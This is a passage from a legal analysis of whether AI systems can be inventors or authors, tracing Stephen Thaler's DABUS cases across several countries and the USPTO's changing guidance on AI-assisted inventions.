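# AI as Inventor or Author: How National Laws Differ and What Follows

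## Inventors, authors and the three ways to treat a machine's output

A patent gives its owner control over the use of an invention for a limited time, and a copyright does the same for a creative work such as a novel, a painting or a computer program. Both rights start with a person, called the inventor in patent law and the author in copyright law. Anyone else, such as an employer, buyer or heir, gets the right through that person. "Originator" can mean either an inventor or an author.

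Since 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has been asking patent and copyright offices around the world to accept that an AI system he calls DABUS, and no human, originated two inventions and a picture. Nearly every office and court that has ruled has refused to recognize a machine as the originator. Countries differ more on what follows from that refusal. In some, nobody gets a right, while in others, officials look for a human behind the machine and treat that person as the originator.

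### How each right comes into being

A patent exists only if someone applies for it. The applicant must disclose the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. In return, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it commercially, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the main conditions in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents. The invention must be new, must not be obvious to a skilled person, and must have some industrial use. A national or regional patent office normally checks these conditions before granting a patent, and rivals can still challenge the patent afterwards, at the office or in court.

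Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, with no application needed. WIPO's *Copyright Registration Systems* traces this principle to Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Copyright protects the expression but not the underlying idea. In the treaty's member states it lasts at least 50 years after the author's death, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on copyright. Many countries also run a voluntary register, which helps an owner prove ownership. In the United States, a domestic author must generally register before suing someone for copying the work, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals ruling on Thaler's picture.

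This difference affects how to read the cases, because a patent office that rejects an application is declining to create a right, while a copyright office that refuses to register a picture is giving its opinion on whether a right already exists.

Both kinds of right are territorial, meaning they apply only in the country or region whose law grants them. There is no world patent, although an applicant can file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which WIPO administers. Each national or regional office then decides for itself whether to grant a patent, so the same invention can be patented in one country but not in another.

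### Why ownership has to start with somebody

Most patents belong to companies, although companies do not usually count as inventors. In Britain, section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone who already had the better claim when the inventor made the invention (typically an employer), or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court read this list as complete, so anyone who is not the inventor has to claim through the inventor. If an engineer designs a valve in the course of her job, she is the inventor, and her employer owns the patent because a separate section of the Act gives it its employees' inventions. Without an engineer, the company would have nobody to claim through.

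Copyright works the same way. In the United States, the author owns the copyright as soon as the work is created. In India, the author is the first owner, subject to listed exceptions such as employment, and an owner can transfer the copyright only through a signed document. A machine cannot own property or sign a document, so it has no copyright to transfer.

The missing quality is legal personality. A legal person is a human, or a body such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights and owe duties. The category has always been somewhat artificial and can be stretched. Indian law, for example, treats a Hindu idol as a legal person for limited purposes, with a human manager acting on its behalf. In its *Copyright Office Order* (2026) on Thaler's picture, the Indian Copyright Office used this example against the idea that DABUS could be an author because a human was willing to act for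 it. The Registrar of Copyrights reasoned that the idol's status came first, and that the manager merely represents a person whom the law already recognises. Thaler's side does not claim that DABUS has that status.

Being a legal person is not always enough to be an originator, though. In Britain a company can own a patent, but only a natural person (a human being) can be the inventor. Some other countries are less strict. Indian law makes the producer of a film its author, and the producer may be a company. Cyprus and Monaco have reported allowing corporate inventors, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the running account that Thaler's legal team keeps of its campaign. Under American law an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff create, which Thaler took as proof that authors need not be human. The D.C. Circuit answered that the word "considered" matters,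 because the work first has a human author and the law immediately transfers the authorship to the employer.

The same judges based their decision on the Copyright Act as a whole, with its references to an author's lifespan, heirs, nationality and intentions. They did not rely on the capacity to own alone, because married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books that qualified for copyright when the law barred them from owning it.

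### Three questions that headlines merge

In July 2021 the South African patent office granted a patent on one of the DABUS inventions. The University of Surrey's *World's first patent awarded for an invention made by an AI* (2021) correctly reported that the patent named an AI as inventor. Government Technology's *Can an AI hold a patent?* answered yes, which was wrong, because DABUS is the inventor on that patent and Thaler is the owner.

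Mistakes like this come from treating three questions as one: whether an applicant can name an AI as the originator, whether the law protects the output at all, and who owns it. An office can answer no to one and yes to another, as the Indian order of 31 August 2026 shows most clearly. The Registrar refused to enter DABUS as the author. But he found the picture original enough for copyright, and found that Thaler had caused its creation and could ordinarily be its first owner if he entered himself as the author. Thaler declined, and the application failed. Someone who read only the result would think that India denies copyright to pictures from AI systems, which is close to the opposite of what the Registrar decided.

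Still, the questions are linked. Where ownership can only come from an inventor or author, refusing to recognize the machine as one also rules out protection and ownership, unless the law treats a human as the inventor or author instead. Countries differ on whether the law does this and on how much that human must have done.

### The three rules

Under the *human-only rule*, output with no human originator carries no rights, and anyone may use it. American copyright law is the standard example. Thaler told the US Copyright Office that a machine had made his picture on its own, the Office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. On those facts, anyone in the United States may copy and sell the picture. A company that cannot patent an invention, however, may be able to keep it secret. Thaler's team argues that patents on AI-generated inventions would lead firms to disclose work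 they might otherwise keep confidential.

Under the *attribution rule*, the law treats a person behind the machine as the originator, even if that person did not shape the output. The Indian order applies a rule of this kind. India's Copyright Act has a category of computer-generated works (as do British law and some related systems, with varying definitions), and the author of such a work is "the person who causes the work to be created". However, the Registrar required a real connection between what the person did and the particular work, so owning or building the computer system is not enough by itself.

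Under the *machine-named rule*, the AI system may be recorded as originator, with a human or company as owner, as in the South African patent. Because a machine cannot own anything, defenders of this rule must explain how the owner acquires the right. Thaler's lawyers relied on accession, an old property-law doctrine by which the owner of a tree owns its fruit and the owner of a cow owns its calf. They argued that whoever owns DABUS likewise owns what it produces. But the doctrine comes from the law of physical things. Someone can possess a calf before any question of title arises, whereas a patent exists only because an office grants it to a person whom the statute allows to have it. British judges rejected the argument on roughly that ground.

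A country can have different rules for patents and for copyright, so a question about its law on AI often has two answers.

### Thaler, Abbott and the design of the test cases

Thaler is the founder and chief executive of Imagination Engines. DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", though no one has shown that it is sentient. *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* (Butler, 2019), written for the University of Surrey, describes a system in which many neural networks produce new ideas by altering their interconnections. A second system of networks picks out ideas with important consequences and reinforces the ones it predicts to be novel and salient.

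The legal side of the campaign comes from Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey. He had argued in print since 2016 that the output of AI systems should qualify for patents and copyrights, and that applicants should label it as AI output. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* describes the campaign as growing directly out of that scholarship. Lawyers in many countries file and litigate the cases without pay.

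The two inventions are modest. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with each pit on the inside forming a bulge on the outside. The shape lets containers lock together and is supposed to improve grip and heat transfer. The other is a light for attracting attention, for instance in an emergency. It flickers at about four pulses a second in an irregular pattern meant to stand out from competing signals. The patent papers call it a "neural flame".

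The picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, belongs to a series depicting a simulated near-death experience (Barnes, Abboud and Hechmer, 2022, *A Recent Entrance to Copyright Protection*). Thaler named the "Creativity Machine" as its author in his American application and DABUS in India. None of the rulings depended on this discrepancy, but it shows how much these cases rely on Thaler's own description of his systems.

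Thaler chose to apply first in Britain, in October and November 2018, because the patent office there can make a preliminary check of whether an invention is new and inventive before it considers who the inventor is. According to his team, both applications passed that check. In July 2019 he filed the forms naming DABUS as the inventor, so the remaining dispute would be almost entirely about the inventor. He then combined the two applications into one international application and took it into 18 jurisdictions.

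The other part of the design was Thaler's denial that he had contributed anything inventive himself. His British patent attorney wrote that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". In the American patent case, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit recorded his position that he had no part in conceiving the inventions. Under American law, an inventor is someone who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. On the American copyright form, Thaler wrote "Created autonomously by machine". His team says the reason for the denial was candour. False statements about inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada, and the team thinks it unfair to human inventors if people take credit for inventive work they did not do. There was also a tactical reason, whether or not it was the main one. If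 Thaler had listed himself as inventor from the start, the patent offices would probably have processed the applications like any others, and no court would have had to decide what happens when there is no human originator.

A drawback of this approach is that the courts ruled on a premise nobody had tested. The UK Supreme Court said that no one had investigated whether DABUS really generated the inventions, and that the result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In the American copyright case, he did argue that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider the argument because he raised it too late.

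There is some reason to doubt that DABUS produced its output autonomously, at least for the picture. By Thaler's own account in India, he took the photographs on which the system trained, selected the thesaurus entries and sentences, and wrote the short descriptions linking images to words. He says that this was all preparation and that DABUS produced the final image without a prompt. On the same facts, the Registrar considered Thaler to be the person who caused the picture to exist. Whether the picture is autonomous output, meaning that no human supplied its expressive content, or AI-assisted output, meaning that a human made a contribution the law counts, depends partly on how much weight the preparation deserves. Thaler's applications simply declared the output autonomous.

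So the rulings are poor guides to ordinary work with AI. A chemist who uses a model to propose molecules and then picks, tests and alters them is in a different position from Thaler, and so is an illustrator who reworks a generated image. The D.C. Circuit stressed that its decision does not bar copyright in works people make with AI assistance, and it left open how much the human has to contribute. Later British and European patent applications named Thaler himself as the inventor, on the ground that he had caused DABUS to produce the inventions, but both offices refused them too.

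## South Africa and Australia: where an AI was accepted as inventor

On 28 July 2021 South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC), which runs the patent office, granted patent 2021/03242 by publishing its acceptance in the official Patent Journal. The patent names the inventor as "DABUS, The invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". The office gave no reasons for the grant. Two days later Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled, in 228 paragraphs of reasons, that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian patent law too. The ruling did not grant a patent.

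### What the South African office checked

South Africa's patent office grants a patent if the forms are in order, without examining the content of the application. According to Chambers' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, a court considers novelty and inventive step only if someone later sues for infringement or seeks revocation. The office therefore did not have to decide whether Thaler's invention was new or would have been obvious to a skilled person.

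Two formal requirements should still have caused Thaler trouble. An applicant must identify the inventor, and an applicant who is not the inventor must show how he got the right to apply. IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) highlights the wording of the regulations, which require "an assignment or other proof, to the satisfaction of the registrar". A machine cannot sign an assignment, and Thaler's side struck out the line in the standard declaration, Form P3, stating that the applicant acquired the right from the inventor by assignment. According to Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines*, an article by two South African patent attorneys, he lodged nothing else to explain how he had acquired the right.

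The application got past both requirements because it came through the international route, according to *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), which the law firm Adams & Adams wrote two days after the grant. When a South African application is based on an international one under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, the treaty's regulations override the Patents Act wherever the two conflict. Those regulations stop the registrar from asking for evidence of the inventor's identity if the international application contains a declaration of inventorship, unless she reasonably doubts that the declaration is true. Thaler's application contained one, naming DABUS. Under a directive the registrar issued in April 2009, the office also asks for no proof of the right to apply if the same applicant made both the international application and the earlier filings it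 was based on, as Thaler had.

Spoor & Fisher think the office should have refused anyway. A declaration that DABUS is the inventor does not explain how Thaler acquired anything from DABUS, and a directive cannot override the Act's requirement of some proof. This seems the better reading, because the directive makes sense as a way to save ordinary applicants paperwork, and it was clear from Thaler's own filing that the usual paperwork could not exist.

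Adams & Adams' later *AI as Inventor Article* suggests that the registrar may have taken a position on machine inventors by accepting the altered form, but there is little to support this. The office had given no explanation when The Conversation's *In a world first South Africa grants a patent listing AI* covered the grant. Without one, nobody can tell whether the office considered the question or accepted the form routinely, so the grant has almost no weight as authority on who can be an inventor.

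### How Justice Beach reached a machine inventor

The treaty route that helped Thaler in South Africa caused his difficulty in Australia. Since 2015 an Australian regulation has required anyone bringing in an international application to name the inventor. A purely domestic application carries no such express requirement. IP Australia, the patent office, told Thaler that he had to name a natural person, and in February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents treated the application as lapsed. He thought one could reasonably argue that machines were now capable of inventing. His difficulty was with section 15(1) of the Patents Act 1990, under which a patent may go only to a person who:

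- (a) is the inventor;
- (b) would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it was granted;
- (c) derives title to the invention from the inventor, or from a person in (b); or
- (d) is the legal representative of a dead person in one of those classes.

The Deputy Commissioner of Patents reasoned that if the inventor is a machine, nobody fits the list of people who can be granted a patent. Justice Beach disagreed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

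Beach began with the word "inventor", which the Act does not define. The ending "-or" or "-er" marks whatever performs the action of the verb. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine, while "dishwasher" can mean either. The Commissioner of Patents relied on dictionaries that define an inventor as "someone who invents". Beach replied that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody needed a definition covering things that invent until such things existed.

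Beach also found nothing in the Act that expressly ruled out a machine as inventor. Copyright law requires a human author and gives authors moral rights, but he saw no equivalent in patent law. Its central test, inventive step, depends on what a hypothetical skilled person would have found obvious, not on the inventor's thought process. Australian courts had also widened the concept of a patentable invention, which goes back to an English statute of the 1620s, as technology changed. Beach thought it made little sense to let the meaning of "invention" evolve but not that of "inventor", when both came from the same statute.

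Beach then considered the Act's object, which is to promote economic wellbeing "through technological innovation and the transfer and dissemination of technology". He thought patents on machine-made inventions would encourage people to build and use inventive machines and, as Thaler's team argues, to disclose what the machines produce. He also borrowed an example from Abbott, the legal scholar behind Thaler's campaign. Someone asks an AI system for a better phone battery and it returns a finished design. If the law requires a human inventor, and the inventor is whoever first recognises the result, the inventor might be an intern who merely read the printout. Beach listed the other candidates (the programmer, the owner, the operator, the trainer and the supplier of the data) and concluded that sometimes none of them would be the inventor. He answered the fear that machines would flood the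 patent office with applications by noting that only a legal person can apply for or own a patent, so a human or a company would always be in control.

Beach still had to find an owner for the invention. He accepted that DABUS could not apply for a patent, own one or assign one. But Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code, and he ran the system. When DABUS produced the invention, Thaler alone came to possess it. In Beach's view, possession together with ownership of the machine gave Thaler title, much as the owner of an animal owns its young. Since "derive" in paragraph (c) can mean to obtain from a source, Thaler had derived title from DABUS, although DABUS never held it. Paragraph (b) might also apply, because if a thief took the design and patented it, Thaler could demand that the thief assign him the patent, and the inventor would have no part in that assignment.

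Beach set aside the Deputy Commissioner's decision and sent the application back for examination. He did not accept everything Thaler said about DABUS and would call it only "semi-autonomous". However, Thaler was not the inventor on the facts the parties had agreed.

### Where the argument breaks

The Commissioner appealed, and on 13 April 2022 five judges sitting as the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the decision in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They read section 15(1) as tracing entitlement to a patent back to the inventor in paragraph (a), who must be a natural person. Anyone in paragraph (b) claims by assignment, so the first assignment has to come from that inventor, and something without a legal identity cannot make one. Anyone in paragraph (c) takes title from the same inventor. The legislative history supported this reading. The Patents Acts of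 1903 and 1952 confined applications to an "actual inventor" and people claiming through one, and nothing in the parliamentary papers for the current Act suggested a change.

Of Beach's steps, the argument from the word "inventor" holds up best but settles the least. It shows that a machine can be called an inventor in ordinary English. The Full Court did not rest its answer on dictionaries, and it conceded that the earlier judgments describing an inventor as a person had never had to consider a machine. The Act contains no express bar on machine inventors, but the Full Court found that its provisions, read together, exclude them.

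The weak step in Beach's reasoning is the transfer of title. Paragraph (c) requires a person to derive *title* from the inventor. On Beach's account, Thaler got the design from DABUS, but he got title by owning the machine and possessing its output. The Deputy Commissioner had already seen this problem in the fruit-tree comparison, because the owner of a tree owns the fruit automatically and the tree transfers nothing. Beach answered that "from" need only indicate a source. That reading would be natural if the paragraph were about deriving the invention, but it is strained when the thing derived is title. The thief example has a similar gap, because Thaler could recover the patent from a thief only if he already had the better right to the invention, which was the point in dispute.

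Beach himself had noticed that section 172 is hard to reconcile with his view. It allows "an inventor, or an inventor's successor in title" to assign an invention to the Commonwealth, which seems to assume that inventors start out with title. He tried to resolve this by reading "successor in title" to include a person who has title to an invention even though its inventor never did.

The Full Court's reading can be disputed. It objected that Beach gave "inventor" one meaning in paragraph (a) and another in (c). Beach could reply that the word means whatever invents in both places, and that (a) covers only inventors who are persons because the section allows grants only to persons. The decision rests mainly on the requirement of a legal relationship between the inventor and the first person entitled to the patent, which the wording of the 1903 and 1952 Acts supports. Older law was looser and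 once counted a person who brought an invention in from abroad as the "true and first inventor", although the judges noted that this usage had since fallen away. The judges did not decide whether Thaler owns what DABUS produces. On their view of section 15, he could own it and still have no claim to a patent.

The argument from the Act's purpose is weak if nobody can obtain title to the patent, because recognising a machine as inventor would then not encourage anyone to build inventive machines. The judges also objected to Beach's method, which in their view came close to choosing a desirable policy, attributing it to the Act and then calling it the Act's purpose. The object clause gives him little support, because its second sentence refers to balancing the interests of producers, owners, users and the public, and more patents are good for some of these groups and costly for others. Beach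 had illustrated his point with several pages of material on AI in drug research that was not in evidence.

### What the appeal courts left undecided

Beach seems to have been moved most by the complaint that refusing machine inventors makes useful inventions unpatentable for want of a human inventor. The Full Court did not accept the complaint as he had put it. Whether somebody is an inventor is a question of law, so the parties could not settle it by agreeing that Thaler was not one, and the case had never explored whether the invention had a human inventor. The judges added that a court looking into this might have to consider that Thaler owned the code and the computer and paid the running costs. This is odd, because under their own test an inventor is someone who materially contributes to the inventive concept, and paying to run a computer is not such a contribution.

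The Full Court treated the complaint about inventions with no human inventor as a matter of policy. It asked whether the law should redefine "inventor" to include AI and, if so, whether the patent should go to the owner of the machine, the developer of the software, the owner of the source code or the person who supplied the data. It also asked whether the standard for inventive step should change. The judges wanted these questions answered "with some urgency". They did not name Parliament in that passage, but they had refused to set the policy themselves, and only Parliament can rewrite the definition.

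Thaler asked the High Court, Australia's highest, for special leave (permission) to appeal. On 11 November 2022 Justices Gordon, Edelman and Gleeson refused it, with costs. Gordon, speaking for the court, said the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the question of principle, according to Dunlop's *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*. The judges were concerned that they could not examine whether Thaler was in fact the inventor, because the Commissioner had rejected the application at the formalities stage, according to *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022) by Allens, the firm that acted for Thaler in the Full Court. Patentology (2022), an Australian patent blog, reported that at the hearing the judges seemed open to the idea that such a case might have a human inventor after all, or that someone might be entitled to a patent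 with no inventor. Thaler had agreed the facts so that the courts would have only a legal question to decide, and those agreed facts were a large part of why the High Court refused to hear the appeal.

Spoor & Fisher call it settled that an inventor under Australian law must be a natural person, while IPwars' *Thaler (DABUS) is donged Down Under* (2022) stresses that the High Court did not say so. Both are right, because the patent office has to follow the Full Court, but the High Court could still decide otherwise in a case with better facts.

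### Whether the South African patent could survive a challenge

The Australian argument matters in South Africa because a South African court would have to address the question that the patent office skipped. Section 61 of the *Patents Act, 1978* (Acts Online, 1978) lets anyone apply at any time to revoke a patent. The first ground is that the owner was not entitled to apply under section 27, which covers the inventor and "any other person acquiring from him the right to apply". A challenger would start in the Court of the Commissioner of Patents in Pretoria, with appeals to the Supreme Court of Appeal and then the Constitutional Court. Thaler says he is not the inventor, so he would have to show that he acquired the right from DABUS.

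Thaler would find it harder to show that he holds the right to apply under the South African Act than under the Australian one, where he failed. *AI as Inventor Article* points out that "him" in the South African Act suggests a human inventor, and that "acquire" suggests a more deliberate transfer than "derive" in the Australian Act. It replies that the South African Act also uses "him" for applicants and owners, who may be companies, and that a statute on agricultural pests counts goods produced through other goods as "acquired", which might support ownership of a machine's output by operation of law. The pests statute is weak support, though, and section 27 refers to acquiring the right to apply *from* the inventor, a right DABUS never had.

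IPKat reports the view of two commentators, Thaldar and Naidoo, that South African courts interpret statutes by their purpose and that recognising DABUS would serve the national policy of promoting innovation. IPKat objects that naming an inventor may also serve to assign responsibility for harm, but the applicant and the owner are still legal persons who can be held responsible. The wording of section 27 is a larger obstacle, and the patent would probably be revoked if someone challenged it. A challenger could also argue that the invention was not new or inventive, questions that no South African examiner has considered.

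Spoor & Fisher's review of the patent in late 2022 mentions no court challenge. A rival has little reason to pay for one unless Thaler tries to enforce the patent or it blocks a product. If he keeps paying the yearly fees, the patent can run until September 2039, 20 years from the international filing date.

The office's practice has changed little since the grant. In 2022 it began a trial of full examination, but only to train its examiners. The reports were not binding and stayed out of the official files, according to CIPC's *SSE Experiential Learning Notice* (2022). In February 2026 Chambers still described South Africa as a non-examining country. A planned Patents Bill would phase in examination, starting in fields where the office has the staff or public policy calls for it, such as chemistry, computing and engineering. It would also let outsiders comment on pending applications and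 oppose patents after grant, according to Barnard's *Upcoming Patents Bill and Design Amendment Bill to Bring Significant Changes* (2026). The government expected to publish the Bill for comment in February 2026. Neither Barnard nor Adams & Adams' *South Africa Prepares Major Patent and Design Law Reforms* lists a definition of "inventor" among the changes.

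## United States patents: the human must conceive the invention

Unlike the Australian Act, the American Patent Act has, since 2011, defined "inventor". Under section 100(f), the inventor is "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, or "the individuals collectively" if several people did so together. When Thaler's case reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases from across the country, the deciding question was whether an AI system can be an individual.

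### Why an AI system is not an "individual"

Thaler filed his American applications for the container and the light in July 2019. In place of the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. Inventors must submit a sworn statement, so he supplied one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to him. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told him to name a valid inventor. He challenged this and lost at the USPTO in April 2020, in a federal district court in Virginia in September 2021, and in the Federal Circuit in August 2022.

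Judge Stark, writing for three judges, relied mainly on the text of the Patent Act. The Supreme Court had held in 2012, interpreting a different statute, that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Nothing in the Patent Act indicates otherwise. It refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to declare what they believe about their own inventorship. The judges did not decide whether an AI system can hold beliefs, but they noted that Thaler had needed to make DABUS's declaration for it. The court's earlier decisions had ruled out companies and governments as inventors.

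Thaler pointed out that section 101 offers a patent to "whoever" invents something, a word that covers companies elsewhere in the Act. The judges replied that section 101 is subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. He also relied on section 103, under which how someone made an invention does not count against it. The judges said that provision concerns obviousness, not who can be an inventor. They dismissed his argument about encouraging innovation and disclosure, which had impressed Justice Beach in Australia, as speculative and unsupported by the text. The South African patent did not help him either, because the office there "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

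This is a firmer basis for refusing a machine inventor than the Australian appeal judges had. Congress was probably not thinking about machines when it wrote "individual" into the definition, but a court cannot easily read the word differently for that reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023.

But the ruling covers very little of what companies do with AI. The judges expressly left open whether inventions made by humans with the help of AI can qualify for patents. They also accepted Thaler's account of his role, which the USPTO had not disputed. So an American application cannot name an AI system as an inventor, but the ruling gives no guidance on how much a human must do to be the inventor.

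### Conception and joint inventors

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The leading case is *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), which supplies most of the test in USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). An inventor must have a specific, settled idea of a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea is complete once someone with ordinary skill in the field could put it into practice without extensive research or experiment. Putting it into practice, which patent lawyers call reduction to practice, does not normally make someone an inventor, so a machinist who cuts a valve from an engineer's drawings is not its inventor.

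Conception is more complicated in chemistry and biology, because a scientist often cannot know whether an idea is right until an experiment works. USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), since replaced by the 2025 notice, gives the example of *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001). An inventor hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size, and the Federal Circuit held that this hope did not amount to conception. In such cases, conception and reduction to practice can happen together, when the experiment succeeds. An accidental creation does not count as conceived until somebody recognises what they have made.

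Joint inventors do not each need to conceive the whole invention. In *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) the Federal Circuit set out what each of them must do:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or, in some cases, its reduction to practice;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

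A person who fails any one of these Pannu factors is not an inventor. Joint inventors need not work together or contribute equally, and they need not all contribute to every claim. (The claims are the numbered statements in a patent that define what it covers, and most patents have several.)

*In re VerHoef* (2018) shows that a single suggestion from someone else can prevent a person from being the sole inventor. VerHoef was working on a dog harness and saw that he needed a way to connect its cord to the dog's toes, and another person, Lamb, suggested how to do it. The Federal Circuit held that VerHoef was not the sole inventor because Lamb's solution was a significant contribution. If a language model had made the same suggestion, there would have been no other person to name as an inventor, and it is unclear whether VerHoef would then have been the sole inventor.

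### The Patent Office's two answers

The USPTO issued its first guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. The Office reasoned that if joint inventors must each make a significant contribution, a person working alone with an AI system must make one too. It therefore applied the Pannu factors to that person, as if the system were a second contributor that the application could not name. It acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them.

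The notice came with principles for applying the test. Giving a problem to an AI system might not make someone an inventor, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could. Recognising the value of the system's output would not necessarily be enough, especially if that value would be obvious to others in the field. Significantly altering the output might be enough, as might a successful experiment with it in some situations. A person who designed or trained the system with a specific problem in mind could qualify, but someone who only owned or supervised it could not. The Office also published two worked examples, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and the other about a compound for treating cancer.

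In November 2025 a new director, John Squires, withdrew the entire 2024 notice. The USPTO now uses the Pannu factors only to compare humans with one another. If just one human is involved, there is no joint inventor to consider, and the question is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. If several humans are involved, the factors apply among them, whether or not they used AI. The Office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and accepts that they may "generate ideas". To show that inventors may take ideas from elsewhere, it cites a Supreme Court decision from the 1850s, which held that Samuel Morse was still an inventor even though he had received information and advice from the best sources.

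Neither notice rests on a change in the law. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, attribute the switch to the change of administration and say examiners are now encouraged to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents under the same precedents. The new notice implements a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025).

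The main change for an applicant working alone is that she no longer has to weigh her contribution against the model's. Squires's notice also omits the 2024 notice's advice that patent attorneys might need to ask whether and how their clients had used AI, and its reminder to disclose any evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. The duty of candour behind both passages still applies, because it comes from a separate regulation. The Office still presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and it still rejects any application that names an AI system. It also still refuses priority, the right to rely on the date of an earlier foreign filing, if that filing named only an AI system. If the foreign filing named both a human and an AI system, the American application must list only the human.

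The 2025 test is stricter on paper but probably easier to meet in practice. In 2024 a lone user had to contribute significantly to the conception. Now she must have conceived the invention herself, but whatever the model supplied counts as the product of her tool. How much easier this makes the test depends on whether a person can conceive an idea by reading it on a screen. The 2024 notice suggested that she cannot, relying on *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which someone who took another's invention and appreciated its value had not conceived it. The 2025 notice does not discuss that case, and if a model is only a tool, the user has not taken the invention from anybody.

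*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law journal article, argues that the Office treats who conceived an invention and whom the law allows an applicant to name as the same question. According to the version on the website of the law firm Sterne Kessler, the comparison with laboratory equipment holds when an AI system merely checks a result but fails when it supplies the structure of a molecule or the method of making it. This seems right. If a scientist had given Morse a complete design for the telegraph, the scientist would have been the inventor, so the decision about Morse does not settle cases in which a model supplies the complete design. The article proposes letting the owners of inventions apply without naming an inventor, which would require a change to the statute.

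Courts do not have to follow either notice. The USPTO said in 2024 that its guidance did not have the force of law. It did not say so in 2025, but the new notice is also guidance for examiners, and the Federal Circuit interprets the Patent Act for itself. Schwegman's *WURC vs. WORK*, a law firm's article on a different patent question, describes the court as applying its own precedents "without deference" to the Office. An applicant could therefore obtain a patent under the 2025 notice and lose it years later, if a competitor accused of infringement obtains the prompts and uses them to challenge the patent.

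### Two prompts and the claims they support

Suppose two chemists, Ana and Ben, give the same model the same data on how tumour cells respond to thousands of compounds.

Ana asks the model to find any cancer therapy in the data. The model proposes a compound that nobody has made before and predicts that the compound will stop a type of lung tumour by blocking an enzyme. Ana has the compound made, and it works as predicted. Her company applies for a patent on the compound and names her as the inventor.

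Ana probably did not conceive the compound. When she wrote the prompt, she had a goal but no solution in mind, and she had not even chosen a type of tumour. Once she had read the answer, she knew everything in the claim, and any competent chemist could have made the compound from the description. But the idea must form in the inventor's mind, and Ana received it complete. Having the compound made and confirming the prediction looks like reduction to practice. She would have a better case if the model's predictions were so unreliable that only her experiment could show which compound worked, or if she had changed the molecule to make it safe. The USPTO might well grant the patent anyway, because it presumes that she is the inventor and would have little reason to ask about the prompt.

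Ben's prompt is much more specific. He names a target, a mutant enzyme that the tumour needs to grow. He describes how the molecule should work, by binding to a pocket on the side of the enzyme and holding the enzyme in its inactive shape. He also sets a rule to keep only molecules that bind the mutant enzyme at least a hundred times more strongly than the normal one. The model proposes 40 molecules, and Ben uses the rule to choose one.

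Ben is in a stronger position than Ana, but how strong depends on what he claims. If he claims the method of selecting molecules by his rule, he had the whole idea before the model produced anything. If he claims a treatment that blocks the enzyme at that pocket, his idea was specific, but it was complete only if an ordinary chemist could then have found a working molecule without extensive research. Otherwise it was still a research plan. As capable models become standard equipment, a court might regard such a search as routine, and Ben's conception would then be complete earlier.

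The molecule itself is the hardest claim for Ben to support. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which the 2024 notice cites, the Federal Circuit required an idea of the invention's structure and a workable method of making it. Ben did not have the structure until the model produced it. Under the 2024 notice, he could have argued that his prompt was a significant contribution because he built it to elicit a particular kind of solution. Under the 2025 notice, he would argue that the structure came from his tool and that he conceived the molecule when he chose it. If a human colleague had supplied the structure, the colleague would have been an inventor, and Ben might have qualified as a joint inventor by contributing the target and mechanism. Without such a colleague, it is uncertain whether Ben's contribution is enough.

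### Fortress Iron and the claim nobody invented

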